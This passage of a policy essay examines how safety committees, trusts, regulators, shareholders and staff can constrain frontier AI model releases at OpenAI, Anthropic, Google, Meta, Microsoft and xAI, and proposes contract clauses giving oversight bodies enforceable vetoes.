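The protection has two gaps that matter for governance bodies. First, engineers whose work isn't about safety risks may fall outside it, even if they see a log that reveals such a risk. (California's general whistleblower law still covers them if they report a breach of law.) Second, SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and an outside trustee or a member of a nonprofit's committee probably doesn't count as one of those people. An employee who warns the SSC or the LTBT may therefore have less protection than one who warns the attorney general. Large developers must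 also run an anonymous reporting channel and brief their directors on it every quarter, but the briefing requirement doesn't extend to trustees, because they aren't directors.

SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe the internal governance that ensures the company follows it, but a company can satisfy this with managers alone, without a safety committee or a trust. But the law could still help a committee. Not For Private Gain notes that a company can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own framework. If the framework required the committee's written consent to release any model above a certain threshold, a release without consent would be a violation, and the attorney general could act on it.

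Campaigners should ask for that sentence, but it would not be enough. A company may revise its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, so the framework should also require the committee's consent to revisions. The $1 million penalty is also only 0.2% of the $500 million that an early release earned in the earlier example, and bad publicity would probably cost the company more.

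Proving a violation is also difficult when the company wrote the rule. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high hacking ability. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026), OpenAI replied that the requirement didn't apply to this model. No penalty is publicly known to have followed. A violation would be much harder to dispute if the rule required a named committee's signature.

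Staff also have leverage that doesn't depend on any statute. California generally refuses to enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, so researchers can leave at short notice. In 2023, OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision by threatening to leave. Staff might not use this power to defend a safety body, since that revolt defeated one. They are most likely to help if the body has explained its decision to them and if obeying it won't make them miss a chance to sell shares.

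Companies can also give employees reasons to leave quietly. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise in writing never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. Enforcers benefit when former staff can speak freely. Bonta's complaint, for example, quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

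### Which routes are fast enough

The times below are rough estimates for a dispute over a model that is due out in two weeks.

| Route, fastest first | Likely time to a first result | Could it stop the release? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff refuse to work on the release, or threaten to leave | Days | Yes, if enough of the people it needs take part |
| The governance body asks a court for a temporary order | Days to a few weeks | Yes, if its right to refuse is clear |
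| An attorney general asks for a temporary order | Weeks, if the evidence is ready | Possibly |
| The body asks a court to decide who the directors are | One to three months | Only if the court freezes the release meanwhile |
| A shareholder demands board records | Months | No |
| An attorney general seeks a penalty under SB 53 | Many months | No |
| Shareholders sue the directors | Two years or more | Very unlikely |
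| An attorney general or a donor takes a full case to judgment | Years | No |

Bonta took four months to sue after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for a state. California's best-known public-nuisance case, over lead paint, began in 2000 and ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. Even Musk's request for an urgent order to block OpenAI's restructuring took about three months, from November 2024 until the judge refused it in March 2025.

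The slow routes still have some value, because directors who expect to explain themselves under oath will keep better records and ask more questions. But only staff and the governance body are likely to know about a bad release before it happens. A demand should therefore concentrate on making it easy for the body to get to court:

> The body may sue in its own name to enforce this agreement, and the company will pay the body's lawyers. The company accepts that releasing a model without the body's consent causes harm that money cannot repair. If the body asks a court to stop a release, the company will not release the model until the court has ruled on a temporary order.

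The first sentence solves the SSC's problem with the overlapping boards. The second matters because a judge will not grant an urgent order if money could make up for the harm later, and Delaware's courts usually accept a company's written admission that money would not be enough. The third prevents the company from launching while the lawyers are still preparing their case. A body could misuse the third sentence to delay a model it had no right to stop, but a court can reject a hopeless request within days.

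> If the body does not act within 14 days of learning of a breach, [attorney general or named charity] may enforce the agreement instead. Any employee or contractor may report a suspected breach directly to the body and to that enforcer, and the company will treat the report as it would a protected report to the state.

An enforcer needs a contractual right to sue, because a charity that cares about the outcome will usually have no standing without one. An attorney general may decline the role at a company that has no nonprofit, so campaigners should have a charity in mind with enough money to hire lawyers at short notice. Companies will probably object to this clause most strongly, because it gives someone they can't dismiss a reason to read their rules closely. They can limit the risk by letting the enforcer seek only compliance and legal costs, not damages.

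## Making the demand of companies that have no such body: Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI all develop advanced models without a trust, a controlling nonprofit or an independent safety committee, so a clause that lets such a body go to court is useless there. Founders can outvote everyone else at Google and Meta, and Elon Musk can do so at SpaceX, which owns xAI. At all four companies, campaigners have to make a smaller demand or find someone with leverage over the people in control.

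### Who approves a release now

Google publishes less about this than Meta or Microsoft. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a "Launch Review forum" at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, approves new models, but does not name the forum's members. A separate council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, discusses the long-term risks of AI but only makes recommendations, so any outside directors on it have no vote on a release.

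Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is even vaguer. Google can release a model that has reached a danger threshold only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, and the document never identifies that function. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a GovAI staff member, argues that readers can't tell who could block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

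Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* at least names who decides whether to approve a model: the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) identified Wang as the chief AI officer. The same two officers decide how dangerous a model is before Meta adds safeguards. They will also receive every internal report that someone has broken the framework, so Wang would receive any complaint about himself. Meta's board oversees compliance in general but has no stated role in a release.

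At Microsoft, the executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) provides for internal audit and board oversight. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. This promise is stronger than Anthropic's current one, but Microsoft's own executives judge whether the condition is met.

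xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) makes acceptable risk a condition of release and assigns named risks to "risk owners" within the company. Above them is Musk. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, as The Next Web (2026) reported. In SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a preliminary prospectus, the company told investors that he would elect most of its directors through his special Class B shares and the rest through his majority of all votes. Only Class B holders can dismiss him, so he can be fired only if he votes against himself, as investors complained in a letter that Fortune (2026) described.

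Seven experts graded companies' governance for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), giving Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. They didn't grade Microsoft. The grades are only a rough guide to governance structure, because three of the four indicators behind them concern whistleblowing. The panel also finished collecting evidence before xAI published its June framework.

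### Google's council and DeepMind's talks

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics. Its eight members included a behavioral economist, a philosopher and a former US deputy secretary of state. They were supposed to meet four times that year and give Google nonbinding advice. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before its first meeting.

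The choice of members caused the council's collapse, but its design made that easy, because Google had picked every member itself and had signed nothing that would make the council hard to close. A council with its own budget, fixed terms and a say in its membership might have survived losing one or two members.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, Google reportedly agreed to create an ethics board, but it never disclosed the board's members. The founders then negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, such as those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in April 2021, as Parmy Olson reported in The Wall Street Journal the following month.

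By then the founders had very little to bargain with. They had already sold their shares, and Google was paying DeepMind's bills. DeepMind's 2019 accounts show that its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt. Google also needed DeepMind's research more each year for its own products, and in 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, got their trust because they asked for it before taking investors' money.

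Demis Hassabis, the founder who had led DeepMind throughout, has since stepped down as chief executive, according to a headline in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Staff who had trusted him to stand up to Google had no governance structure to rely on when he left.

A more modest panel at DeepMind worked better for a while. In 2016 DeepMind appointed unpaid outsiders to review its work with British hospitals. They had a budget to commission their own investigations and published critical annual reports. But in November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the health team, and the panel ended with the move. A parent company can reorganize a subsidiary in this way, so any commitment demanded of a subsidiary should also bind its parent.

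### The joint board of Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI created a Deployment Safety Board with a much clearer job. It reviewed the most advanced models before release, according to *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)*, AGORA's summary of a statement Microsoft gave the British government. Microsoft said the two companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review, in a passage quoted in Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*.

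The board's members apparently all came from the two companies, and it relied on them to submit their models. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's review, the New York Times reported in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then admitted that it had. According to Helen Toner, Sam Altman had misreported this same board's approvals to OpenAI's directors.

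The Indian test is not known to have harmed anyone, but the board failed at the simplest part of its job, seeing a model before the public did. The board is also of little use for the models Microsoft now builds itself, since Microsoft's 2026 framework gives the board no role. A joint committee needs a member who works for neither company and a rule that engineers can't switch on a model without the committee's recorded approval.

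### Meta's Oversight Board

Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61% of Meta's votes, but he has permanently given the company's Oversight Board the final say on particular posts. The board has issued rulings since January 2021, and Meta must obey them unless doing so would break the law. Meta put $130 million into the board's trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022, so it can't punish an unwelcome ruling by withholding that year's funding. Meta chose the board's first four co-chairs, who then helped to choose the other members.

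The board can also recommend changes to Meta's general rules. Meta may refuse, but it has to answer publicly within 60 days. In February 2024 the board ruled on an altered video of President Biden and called Meta's policy on manipulated media incoherent. It urged Meta to label such material, rather than remove it, if the material broke no other rule. Two months later Meta announced that it would label far more AI-generated content.

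The board has no power over products or models. It can't see a model before release, delay its release, or change the systems that determine what users see. It can't even stop Meta from rewriting the content rules. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hate speech. The board complained in April that Meta had acted hastily, but it could only recommend that the company study the effects.

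Zuckerberg probably found it easy to give away the power to rule on controversial posts. His rulings brought him criticism whichever way he decided, and no single post was worth much money. Releasing an important model may be worth billions, so he would be much less willing to let outsiders decide on it.

### How shareholders have voted

Shareholders have repeatedly asked these companies for better oversight of AI, with little success. Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. These proposals are only advisory, so a board could legally ignore one that passed.

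The founders' votes make outside support look smaller than it is. In 2026 a Canadian church pension plan asked Alphabet to put AI oversight in the charter of its board's audit committee. According to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), 461 million of about 12,370 million votes cast supported the proposal, or 3.73%. Class B shares, which the founders and other insiders hold, carry 8,358 million votes. If all of those opposed the proposal, support among everyone else was

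461 ÷ (12,370 − 8,358) ≈ 11.5%

This is the highest figure consistent with the result. If some Class B holders didn't vote, or voted in favor, outside support was lower.

The table applies the same method to other votes. The estimates for Alphabet in 2025 and for Amazon are rougher because they use approximate figures for the founders' votes.

| Meeting | What the proposal requested | Support | Estimated support among outside holders |
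|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2024 | A board committee on AI | About 10% | About 12% |
| Amazon, 2025 | An outside assessment of the board's oversight of AI | 10.27% | About 12% |
| Alphabet, 2025 | An outside assessment of AI-driven advertising | 14.29% | About 43% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Formal AI oversight by the audit committee | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | A report on oversight of the data used for AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
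| Meta, 2026 | A report on oversight of the data used for AI | 10.2% | 32.9% |
| Microsoft, 2024 | A report on the sources of data used for AI | About 36% | About 36%, as no founder controls the vote |

The 2025 Alphabet result comes from PRI, and the vote counts come from TechGraph's *Alphabet shareholders reject all 13 proposals, re-elect entire board*. The Meta estimate, which excludes Zuckerberg's shares, comes from the blog post *Meta AGM Results*. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed all three proposals on data. Outside holders at Alphabet and Meta seem to have supported them about as much as Microsoft's shareholders did, which suggests the estimates are roughly right.

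Investors were much keener on reports than on changes to the board. Glass Lewis attributes this to their reluctance to overrule directors unless someone has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. It may also mean that many investors worry more about lawsuits over training data than about dangerous models. No proposal for a safety committee at Microsoft has come to light. (At Amazon in 2026, a proposal for a workers' council on AI received 0.001% by Glass Lewis's figures, which is so low that it may be an error.)

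Outside investors clearly want more power in general. In 2026, an estimated 96% of Alphabet's outside votes supported giving every share one vote. The proposal still lost because Larry Page and Sergey Brin control almost 53% of the votes. A campaign at Alphabet therefore has to persuade Page and Brin or find a way to compel them.

### What lawsuits and regulators have won

Alphabet opposed the audit committee proposal partly because it had created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. The proposal, which was advisory, received 3.73% of the vote. A lawsuit is a likelier cause of the new committee, though *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that the proposal may have prompted it. Earlier in 2025, Alphabet had settled a case that pension funds brought over its antitrust violations, and it promised a separate board committee on risk and compliance and $500 million of compliance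 spending over ten years.

Meta had a similar experience with a regulator in 2019, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook, as Meta was then called, $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. The settlement required an independent privacy committee on Facebook's board. An independent nominating committee chooses the privacy committee's members, and the FTC said only a supermajority of the board could dismiss them. An outside assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, checks the privacy program and reports to the privacy committee. Zuckerberg could not refuse these terms without fighting the FTC in court.

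A committee created this way can still fail. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order too, which Meta disputed. Neither committee was designed to decide on model releases. But the two settlements are the best evidence that a founder who holds most of the votes will accept limits on his control if the alternative is expensive enough.

### The five powers compared

The table takes the body at each company that comes closest to independent oversight, even where it has nothing to do with AI models.

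| Company and body | Appoint and remove directors | Veto a release | Get information | Spend its own money | Resist abolition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee | No | None published | What managers report to it | No known AI safety staff | Some, while the settlement lasts |
| Meta: Oversight Board | No | No; only decisions on posts | About posts, not models | Yes, from a trust | Strong while the money lasts |
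| Microsoft: board of directors | Shareholders elect the directors | It could overrule executives, but has no stated role | From managers and internal auditors | Yes, but no known AI safety staff | Strong; the law requires a board |
| xAI: SpaceX's board | Musk elects the directors | Only if Musk's directors defy him | What managers report to it | No known AI safety staff | Musk can replace its members |
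| OpenAI: the Foundation and its safety committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | A right to staff, with no sign of use | Strong, with notice to an attorney general |
| Anthropic: Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of seven | Only when a Risk Report relies on rivals' models | Yes, with exceptions | Can request some outside reviews | Moderate; a supermajority can override it |

### What to ask of each company

At Google, the first demand should be for the company to name the "appropriate governance function" and say whether executives can overrule it. This costs almost nothing, and any further demand depends on the answer. At both Google and Meta, campaigners who want a real veto should take the idea to whoever is suing the company. The laws behind California's case against OpenAI cover these companies too, so a state could seek terms like these from any of the four after a serious accident:

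> For [ten] years, the company will not release a model that reaches one of its own danger thresholds until a committee of at least three independent directors approves in writing. The independent directors will choose the committee's members. An expert approved by the attorney general will inspect the company's safety tests every six months and report to the committee and the attorney general. The company will notify the attorney general 30 days before any vote to remove a committee member from the board.

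The last sentence is necessary because a founder who elects the board can replace a stubborn director. Notice gives the attorney general time to ask the court whether the company is evading the settlement, though it won't prevent the replacement.

Of the four companies, Microsoft is the one where shareholders have the best chance of success. No single shareholder controls the vote, and the three largest index-fund managers hold about a fifth of the shares. If those managers supported a safety committee, the board would find it hard to refuse, since directors who ignore a majority vote can lose their seats. Campaigners should ask for a committee that decides when Microsoft's promise to pause applies. Microsoft has already made that promise, so it would give up only the right to make that decision itself.

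xAI is the least promising. Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets companies ban many lawsuits and restrict many shareholder proposals, as The Jerusalem Post reported. A Texas company can require shareholders to own up to 3% of its stock before they sue on its behalf. At the $1.25 trillion value of the merged company in February, that would be $37.5 billion. In a letter to SpaceX, CII (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors, objected to its unequal voting rights, but investors who dislike the terms can do little except refuse to buy.

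The realistic demand at xAI is a behavioral pledge that a government can enforce. The company has responded to pressure from regulators before, restricting Grok's image tools in January 2026 after officials in several countries objected to sexualized pictures of real people. Large customers, including government departments, could also make outside tests of each new model a condition of their contracts.

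### What a narrow body can still do

Founders might accept an outside veto over a decision that is rare and earns them little directly. The best candidate is the publication of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and the company can't get them back. All four companies have published the weights of some models. Google DeepMind currently reserves the right to decide for itself that the benefits of publishing a dangerous model's weights outweigh the risks. A campaigner could ask to move that one judgement:

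> The company will not publish the weights of a model that has reached one of the company's own danger thresholds until a panel of [five] outsiders agrees in writing. It will pay [five] years of the panel's costs into a trust in advance and cannot take the money back. It will respond publicly to the panel's other recommendations within 60 days.

The panel would have no say over models that the company keeps on its own computers, and these are usually its most powerful models. Researchers who rely on open models will also worry that outsiders would refuse releases too often, though the clause does not apply to harmless models. But the panel's members would read real safety assessments and could say publicly when one was poor. Such a body's powers can also expand, as those of Meta's Oversight Board did. The Board could at first hear appeals only about posts that Meta had removed, but within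 months it could also hear appeals about posts left up.
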